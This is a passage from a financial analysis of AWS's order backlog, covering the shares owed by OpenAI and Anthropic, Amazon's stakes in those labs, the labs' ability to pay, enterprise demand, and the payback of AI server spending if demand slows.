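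The labs' contracts make up $248 billion of the $578 billion backlog, or about 43%, if the backlog includes their full value. This estimate could be too high because AWS has already delivered some of the computing. Both contracts also include obligations about how well Amazon's chips perform, and the labs may owe less if the chips fall short. The estimate could be too low if either lab has signed for more since June.

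Total commitments for Amazon's Trainium chip had passed $225 billion by the April call, according to MarketBeat. Six months before that call, Jassy had said that only "a small number of very large customers" used the chip. Most of the commitments therefore probably come from the two labs, which fits the estimate.

Barclays put the labs' share of AWS's revenue this year at 13%, and their share of the backlog is more than three times that. So AWS's backlog is much more concentrated than its current business, and the two labs probably bought most of the "good chunk" of 2028 capacity that Jassy called sold.

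Even so, the contracts come to only about $28 billion a year if spread evenly over eight years for OpenAI and ten for Anthropic. That is half of the roughly $56 billion Barclays expects the labs to pay AWS in 2028. For that forecast to hold, the labs would have to buy far more than they have promised, unless the contracts put much more of the money in their early years.

AWS's competitors depend on the labs to a similar degree. Tunguz noted that Microsoft's $678 billion backlog had grown 84% in a year, but only 25% without OpenAI. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI accounts for at least $217 billion, or 32% of the backlog. If the backlog also includes Anthropic's $44.9 billion, the two labs' share is about 39%.

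### Amazon's stakes in its customers

Amazon is a large shareholder in both labs. The values in its accounts come from the Amazon quarterly report for March.

| $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment by 31 March 2026 | 8 | 15 |
| Value in Amazon's accounts on that date | 74.2 | about 15 |
| Invested or promised since | 5, plus up to 20 | 35 |
| Promised to AWS by the lab | at least 110 | 138 |

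If Amazon provides everything it has promised, it will have put $83 billion into the two labs, about a third of what they have promised to pay AWS. This is the strongest figure for the view that the bookings depend on circular financing, but the labs would still have to find the other two-thirds elsewhere.

The $20 billion for Anthropic is closely tied to AWS's own deliveries:

1. At first, Anthropic can't draw any of the money.
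2. When AWS reaches an agreed milestone in delivering computing capacity, Amazon makes part of the money available.
3. Anthropic decides whether to take it.
4. If it does, Amazon receives new Anthropic shares in return. Before Anthropic's listing, it would have received convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

The arrangement ends 30 months after Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing, in about May 2029. Amazon is offering to help fund a customer just as that customer's bills start to arrive. But Anthropic doesn't have to accept, and it now has enough cash that it may not need to.

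Amazon agreed to buy another $35 billion of OpenAI shares if OpenAI met certain milestones or went public. Zitron says Amazon has already paid.

Amazon gained $16.8 billion on these stakes in the first quarter, mainly on Anthropic. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) linked most of the second quarter's $53.4 billion of non-operating income to Amazon's investments. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon would lose a big customer and much of this paper wealth at the same time, although it had paid only $8 billion for its $74.2 billion stake in the company.

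### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic's headline losses are a poor guide to its finances. It lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge (Dina, 2026, *We must pay Google the difference*). Its operating loss was just over $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

Anthropic's business has improved a lot since then. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion and those costs were 55% of revenue, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. He considered that growth a slowdown by Anthropic's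 standards.

PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic had taken in $126.8 billion of capital without producing any free cash flow over its lifetime. Mowshowitz reached a more favourable conclusion from similar facts. He found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The remaining cash matters more than lifetime free cash flow to a supplier judging whether Anthropic can pay.

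Anthropic's listing then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) shows that the company was selling 97% of the shares in the main offering. If it also received 97% of the proceeds, it now has about $210 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever it has spent since.

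Anthropic's bills are growing quickly too. The September draft of its prospectus showed $518 billion of computing commitments. By 10 November, its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion and ran to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

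If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's bill and the rest is spread evenly, Anthropic would owe about $117 billion a year from October 2027. If its revenue covered only its non-computing costs, the $210 billion would pay for computing until late 2028. That assumption is pessimistic, because third-quarter revenue covered the computing bill as well.

So Anthropic can probably pay for the capacity it has booked for 2027 and 2028, but it needs to grow to pay for what it has booked after that. If computing were still 55% of revenue, a bill of $117 billion would require revenue of about $213 billion a year, a little over three times the third-quarter pace. Anthropic would have to grow about 47% a year to reach that in three years. It recently grew almost that much in one quarter, but few companies this large keep growing that fast.

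Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic has fixed bills for years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time. This mismatch is the main danger, because AWS's long contracts with the labs depend partly on revenue that could disappear long before the contracts end.

### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI is harder to assess because it is private and hasn't published a prospectus. Jassy cited reports in his April letter that OpenAI and Anthropic both had revenue run rates approaching $30 billion. Anthropic's had more than doubled by the third quarter. OpenAI's has probably grown too, but there are no comparable accounts to show by how much.

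PitchBook found that Anthropic had 37 cents of annual recurring revenue for every dollar of capital, while OpenAI had 16 cents. Younger or slower-growing investments would lower that ratio even at a healthy company, so the ratio measures efficiency more than OpenAI's ability to pay its bills next year.

The sums Zitron reported for OpenAI, $73 billion at the end of March and $76 billion from SoftBank, Amazon and its latest fundraising, add up to $149 billion, before subtracting anything it has spent since. Its AWS contracts average about $17 billion a year, and Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in its latest quarter, or $40 billion a year at that pace. If OpenAI's revenue covered all its other costs, $149 billion would pay both companies for about two and a half years.

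OpenAI's position resembles Anthropic's, but Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue already covers its costs, and its recent share sale was a record. OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion but had to settle for $11 billion. On current evidence, OpenAI is therefore the weaker of the two, and it accounts for more than half of what the labs have promised AWS.

### Demand from everyone else

The backlog doesn't fit the sceptics' claim that hardly anyone besides the labs is buying. Without the labs' $248 billion, the backlog would still be $330 billion, compared with $200 billion for all customers a year earlier. Other customers' share therefore grew by at least 65%, unless the labs also account for some of the unexplained $82 billion rise in the third quarter. If they account for all of it, the rest of the backlog still grew by about a quarter.

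Some of this comes from other very large technology companies. Meta committed to "tens of millions of Graviton cores" for AI agents, according to Belcourt. Meta can pay from its advertising business, so this contract doesn't depend on venture capital, but it also isn't evidence that banks or manufacturers are buying much AI.

Bedrock is better evidence of that. Amazon said in July that hundreds of thousands of customers used the service, and that they had spent more in the second quarter than in all previous quarters combined. Spending had risen by 170% in the first quarter. Together, the two claims about spending imply that it grew by at least another 37% in the second.

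Amazon has called Bedrock a multibillion-dollar service without giving its exact revenue, and some of that revenue probably comes from venture-funded startups. But Sid Nag, founder of the research firm Tekonyx, concluded from the July results that "Enterprise AI demand is translating into cloud consumption," as quoted in Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*.

Bedrock's growth also supports the labs. Amazon said that over 100,000 customers run Anthropic's Claude models on AWS, and Anthropic earns revenue from that use. This makes Anthropic more likely to pay its own AWS bill, but it also means that Bedrock and the Anthropic contract share a risk for Amazon, since both would suffer if companies lost interest in Claude.

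Survey figures are much less dramatic than those for Bedrock. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and use at work is rising only gradually, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than before.

The surveys and Amazon's figures can both be right. The Census Bureau counts businesses, so a restaurant that doesn't use AI counts as much as a bank that spends $100 million on it. A few large companies can multiply their spending without changing the survey results much.

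McKinsey's result is more worrying for Amazon. Companies often pay for new technology before it earns them anything, but they rarely keep increasing the budget for years without a return. If the 37% doesn't rise, many of Bedrock's customers may decide they have bought enough.

Business demand is therefore real and growing fast, but it isn't yet large enough to replace demand from the labs. Barclays estimates that AWS's AI revenue from customers other than the labs will be $8.5 billion this year, less than a third of the average $28 billion a year that the labs have promised.

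### What would settle the question

The most useful thing Amazon could publish is the amount of the backlog due in each of the next three years. This would show how much of Jassy's forecast is already covered by customer commitments, and replace the 37% guess with an actual figure.

Amazon could also report the backlog's growth with and without OpenAI and Anthropic, much as Microsoft has done for OpenAI. It would not need to reveal the terms of any contract. If the rest of the backlog were growing by 65%, the claim that AWS depends on two customers would be much weaker.

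For business demand, the missing figure is Bedrock's revenue in dollars, excluding AI startups.

Investors need the labs' own accounts to judge whether they can pay. Anthropic, as a listed company, now has to publish results every quarter, and a yearly schedule of what it owes Amazon would answer most of the remaining questions about its contract. OpenAI's $138 billion commitment will stay harder to judge until the company publishes similar accounts, which it may not do before it goes public.

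## What happens if demand slows?

Demand could slow because an AI lab runs short of money, or because ordinary companies adopt AI later than Jassy expects. A mild slowdown would have little effect on AWS, since it could serve some of the customers it is now turning away. A serious one would leave it with capacity it couldn't sell.

Jassy gave two reasons on the podcast why Amazon could cope with slower demand. Amazon orders servers and networking equipment only a few months ahead, so it can stop ordering if its buildings are emptier than planned. The equipment it already owns also earns back its cost well before it wears out, mostly while a customer is still under contract.

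### Stopping the orders

In 虎嗅网's version of the podcast, Jassy said the buildings would still be very valuable in a slowdown because they last so long. How much Amazon could save depends on how far along each purchase is.

| Item | When Amazon commits the money | Useful life | What Amazon can do in a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | about two years ahead | 30 years or more | finish them and wait for customers |
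| Servers not yet ordered | a few months ahead | five to six years | leave them unordered |
| Servers in storage | already spent | five to six years | install them elsewhere or sell them |
| Servers in use | already spent | five to six years | bill customers until their contracts end |

Jassy's argument therefore holds for most of the servers Amazon would need in 2028, but not for the racks it has taken under Early Rack Receipt, which it has already paid for.

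Amazon's August agreement to buy 2 million GPUs from Nvidia involves much more money. Amazon's plan to sell $8 billion of chips to investors implies a price of roughly $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU, so 2 million would cost $60 billion to $70 billion.

Stopping the orders would also make Amazon's cash position look better at first. If Amazon halved its purchases of property and equipment from their level in the year to September, and its business didn't grow, its free cash flow would rise from −$42.4 billion to about $63 billion. A sudden improvement in 2027 could therefore be a sign that demand has slowed.

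### What Amazon has promised to pay

*Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Amazon's accounts, lists the company's main contractual commitments at the end of 2025. The two that matter most if demand slows are unconditional purchase obligations and leases not yet commenced. Amazon must pay for the purchases even if it no longer wants them. The leases cover property or equipment that it has signed for but not started to use.

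| $ billion due in | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029–30 | After 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional purchase obligations | 19.9 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 13.3 | 35.5 | 84.8 |
| Leases not yet commenced | 5.8 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 13.3 | 61.7 | 96.4 |

These figures mostly support Jassy. The $19.9 billion of purchases due in 2026 was only a tenth of the $200 billion that Amazon then planned to spend that year, and some of it was probably unrelated to data centres. The table also leaves out open orders that are "generally cancellable". If most server orders are of that kind, Amazon could quickly stop buying.

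The leases are less flexible. Nearly two-thirds of the money is due after 2030, so Amazon would still be paying for much of this space long after a slowdown in 2027 or 2028.

Amazon signed the Nvidia agreement eight months after the date of these figures. If the agreement is unconditional, it would raise the $84.8 billion by more than 70% and leave Amazon noticeably less flexible than it was at the start of the year.

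Even so, a slowdown would be very unlikely to threaten Amazon's survival. At the end of 2025, the company had $11.3 billion in debt repayments and interest due in 2027, about 7% of the cash its operations now generate each year. Shareholders would bear most of the loss through lower profits.

### What happened after the pandemic

Amazon has overbuilt before. In 虎嗅网's version of the podcast, Jassy recalled that the company took 25 years to build its warehouse network, then doubled it in 18 months during the pandemic. It spent the next 20 months building a delivery network about the size of UPS's. Costs far exceeded Amazon's expectations. It later split its single American network into eight regional ones, which made deliveries cheaper and faster. Jassy credits that change with the retail growth that followed.

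The episode is a fair precedent for empty data-centre buildings, which Amazon could also grow into, but a poor one for AI chips. A warehouse that stands half empty for three years is still fully usable, whereas a server would have lost at least half its useful life.

Jassy also said that during the pandemic AWS sent engineers to help customers use less computing and cut their bills, which slowed its growth but, in his view, earned their loyalty. If a slowdown in AI came with a wider recession, AWS might lose revenue in the same way from its ordinary customers, who still provide most of its income.

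### Payback in about three years

Accounts of Jassy's payback claim agree fairly closely. Traderzeitung put the average payback period for servers and networking equipment at under three years, and 虎嗅网 put it at about three. Both 虎嗅网 and 叶 said contracts usually run five years.

Jassy's April letter, as published by Amazon, supports only part of this. It gives the same five-to-six-year server life but no contract length or payback period. Jassy wrote that free cash flow and the return on invested capital become "cumulatively quite attractive a couple years after being in service", which is compatible with three years but much vaguer.

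A short payback period is reassuring only if the income lasts long enough. Suppose AWS buys $100 of servers that earn $35 a year after running costs such as electricity and repairs (illustrative figures, not Amazon's). The servers pay for themselves in two years and ten months. The yearly return is the interest rate at which a $100 loan would produce the same income.

| What happens to the income | Total over five years | Total over six years | Yearly return, five years | Yearly return, six years |
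|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $35 | $175 | $210 | 22% | 26% |
| Halves after year three | $140 | $157.50 | 14% | 18% |
| Halves after year one | $105 | $122.50 | 2% | 7% |

The servers earn back their cost in every case, so Jassy's defence holds even in quite a severe fall. After a normal first year, income could drop by 54% and AWS would still get its $100 back within five years. But a return of 2% a year would be bad for shareholders, who could earn more from government bonds in most years.

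The timing of the fall in income matters more than whether the servers last a sixth year. If income halves after year one instead of year three, AWS earns $35 less. A sixth year adds only $17.50 in either case.

Servers also need a building and electricity. Suppose these cost another $50 for every $100 of servers, which fits the earlier assumption that racks are two-thirds of a site's cost. AWS's profit after five years depends on whether anyone wants the building after that.

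| What happens to the income | Servers alone | Building stays in use for 30 years | Building stands empty after year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $35 | +$75 | +$67 | +$25 |
| Halves after year three | +$40 | +$32 | −$10 |
| Halves after year one | +$5 | −$3 | −$45 |

The middle column includes only five of the building's 30 years in the cost of these servers, while the last column includes all 30. An empty building keeps its value only if demand recovers, so Jassy's two defences could fail together in a long slump.

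Leaving servers in storage also reduces the return. If racks wait six months for electricity, and newer chips make them obsolete five years after Amazon bought them, they earn money for only four and a half years. Even if they earn at a steady rate, their total income falls from $175 to $157.50, which cuts the profit on the servers by almost a quarter.

### If a customer stops paying

A five-year contract should prevent the bad cases in these tables. If an AI lab pays to the end, AWS receives its $175 however far rents fall, and the lab bears the loss of paying the original price for old chips. The dispute over how long chips last then matters mostly to the lab.

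The lab might try to renegotiate if the market price fell below what it was paying. But according to Cape Fear Advisors, sellers already price contracts of five years or more at a quarter to just under half of the short-term rate, so rents for comparable machines would have to fall by more than half before a typical customer could save money by leaving. Rents for old chips could easily fall that far in five years, though.

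Default is a bigger danger than renegotiation. If OpenAI ran out of money, AWS would have to find other customers for its machines. According to 鲍, Jassy said on the October earnings call that he expected six to eight roughly equal frontier models within two to three years. If he is right, AWS would have several other labs to approach, and losing any one of them would matter less.

However, six to eight similar models would compete on price, and Gary Marcus expects the labs to make poor profits for much the same reason. The other labs could take over a failed competitor's machines if they were winning its customers, but if they all had too few customers, they would be giving up machines too.

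AWS would also find Trainium machines harder to rent out again than Nvidia ones. Many companies already use Nvidia's chips, but Trainium, which OpenAI has booked on a large scale, had only a few very large users in late 2025. A new customer might have to adapt its software first, unless it used Trainium indirectly through Bedrock. Amazon says Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium, so growth in Bedrock would make these machines easier to reuse.

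### How long AI chips keep earning

Chips usually become uneconomic before they wear out. A chip becomes uneconomic when it earns less than it costs to run, or when its owner could make more by giving its space and electricity to a newer one.

On 1 January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, according to *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its 2025 annual accounts. It did so because technology was advancing faster, particularly in AI. For $60 billion of servers, this change would raise annual depreciation from $10 billion to $12 billion. Amazon had little reason to lower its reported profit unless it believed the shorter estimate.

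Nvidia's A100 was six years old in October 2026, and the rents that Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs described that month suggest that chips have a longer useful life. The higher short-term prices for older Trainium chips suggest the same.

Both can be right, because Amazon was estimating a chip's normal life and Privorotsky was describing a shortage. Customers who can't get a new chip will pay well for an old one. If demand slows enough for them to choose between the two, they will want a big discount on the old one.

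A shortage of electricity can also shorten the time a chip stays in use. Suppose a data centre has no spare power, and an old rack earns $1 million a year after running costs. A new rack that uses the same electricity would earn $3 million a year after running costs and cost $4 million to buy. Replacing the old rack would earn the owner an extra $2 million a year, enough to recover the purchase price in two years. With spare power, the owner could keep both racks running.

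High rental prices for the A100 are good evidence that some chips can still be useful after six years, but they are a poor guide to what today's chips will earn in 2031. Amazon's assumption of a five-year useful life seems safer for AI servers.

### What return would justify the spending

Wallstreetcn, which published 叶's article, had covered returns on AI spending twice in the month before the podcast. On 25 September it reported Goldman Sachs's calculation of a reasonable return on AI capex heading towards $1.7 trillion. On 12 October it asked whether investors were underestimating the return on Amazon's AI spending. Goldman calculated how much the whole industry must earn, which doesn't show whether Amazon will earn enough.

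The industry's target depends heavily on how long the chips last. As a rough illustration, with assumptions that are not Goldman's, suppose companies spend $1.7 trillion, two-thirds of it on servers and the rest on buildings that last 30 years, and investors want a 10% annual return.

| Life of the servers | Income needed each year, after running costs |
|---|---|
| Three years | about $516 billion |
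| Five years | about $359 billion |
| Six years | about $320 billion |

Even the lowest figure is well above AWS's current revenue run rate of $184 billion, before running costs. If chips last three years rather than six, the industry needs to earn about 60% more. Much of the disagreement over whether AI spending is sensible could therefore come from different assumptions about how long chips last, even among people who expect the same demand.

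Amazon's recent results suggest a good return so far. According to Amazon, AWS's quarterly operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, an increase of $25.6 billion annualized. Amazon starts billing customers well after it pays for new capacity, so much of that increase probably came from the $115.9 billion of property and equipment it bought in the year to September 2025. The annualized increase, which is net of depreciation, equals 22% of that spending.

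This comparison is crude. The $115.9 billion includes warehouses, which makes the return look too low, while higher prices on older machines make it look too high. The comparison also covers a much smaller round of spending during a shortage. Amazon will have to earn a return on the machines it is buying for 2027 and 2028 in a market with far more supply.

Trainium could raise the return. Jassy wrote in April that he expected it to eventually save Amazon tens of billions of dollars of capex a year. In 虎嗅网's version of the podcast, he said its price-performance was 30% to 40% better than that of similar hardware. At 35%, AWS could do the work of $100 of other servers with about $74 of Trainium, and if it still earned $35 a year, the payback period would fall to just over two years. But Jassy also wants inference to be much cheaper so that ordinary companies will use it, and AWS wouldn't keep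 any savings it passed on to customers.

### Signs that would separate the four readings

The four readings of Jassy's remark predict nearly the same conditions during a shortage, with machines full and prices high. They differ more about what happens as new data centres open.

| Reading | Rents | Contracts | Machines with power | AWS's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand will last | fall slowly as supply grows | customers renew, and few cancel | stay full | holds up |
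| Power and buildings are short | fall where new sites open | customers renew at lower prices | fill as soon as they open | slips as the shortage ends |
| Demand costs too much to meet | may not change much | customers keep paying | stay full | falls as depreciation grows |
| AI is a bubble | fall even where little new capacity opens | labs cancel or renegotiate | stand idle | falls suddenly |

Rental prices will probably react first, because they change within days, while most AWS contracts last for years. They are hard to interpret without supply figures. If the industry adds 43 gigawatts in 2027, as SemiAnalysis expects, some drop in rental prices would be normal even with strong demand, but the same drop after only 25 gigawatts would be more worrying.

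Contract renewals will take longer to provide evidence about chip life. A five-year contract that starts in 2026 doesn't end until 2031, so the first evidence will come from older and shorter contracts. The renewal price matters as much as the renewal itself. Renewing a four-year-old server at 80% of the original price would strongly support a long chip life, but renewing it at 20% would give very little support.

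Investors can look for signs of cancellations in changes to the backlog. If AWS delivers its $578 billion backlog evenly over about 5.5 years, the backlog shrinks by roughly $26 billion a quarter. If AWS also signs $30 billion of new contracts in a quarter, the backlog should end that quarter at about $582 billion. If Amazon instead reported $540 billion, customers would have cancelled or renegotiated about $42 billion. Outsiders can make this estimate only when they know roughly what AWS has signed, and a large new contract could hide a large cancellation.

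Idle servers in a working data centre would show that Amazon is short of customers. Servers stored in a warehouse would not, because Amazon may just lack the power to run them. Engineers told InfoQ that they had trouble renting ordinary servers at AWS and elsewhere, and an end to that trouble would be one early sign of slowing demand.

Another way to check for slowing demand is to compare AWS's revenue with its power capacity, which Amazon's plan implies will grow by about 41% a year. If revenue grew by only 25%, revenue per unit of power would fall by about 11%, so AWS would be charging less or leaving machines unused. New sites can also take time to fill, so a full year of such figures would be stronger evidence than a single quarter.

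A fall in AWS's operating margin would come later but be harder to dismiss. AWS had costs of about $28.2 billion in the third quarter, and much of that is depreciation and other spending that it can't cut quickly. If revenue fell by 10% and costs stayed the same, the margin would drop from almost 39% to about 32%. If the margin fell that far while revenue was still growing by 40%, it would suggest that AWS had plenty of customers but was paying too much to serve them.
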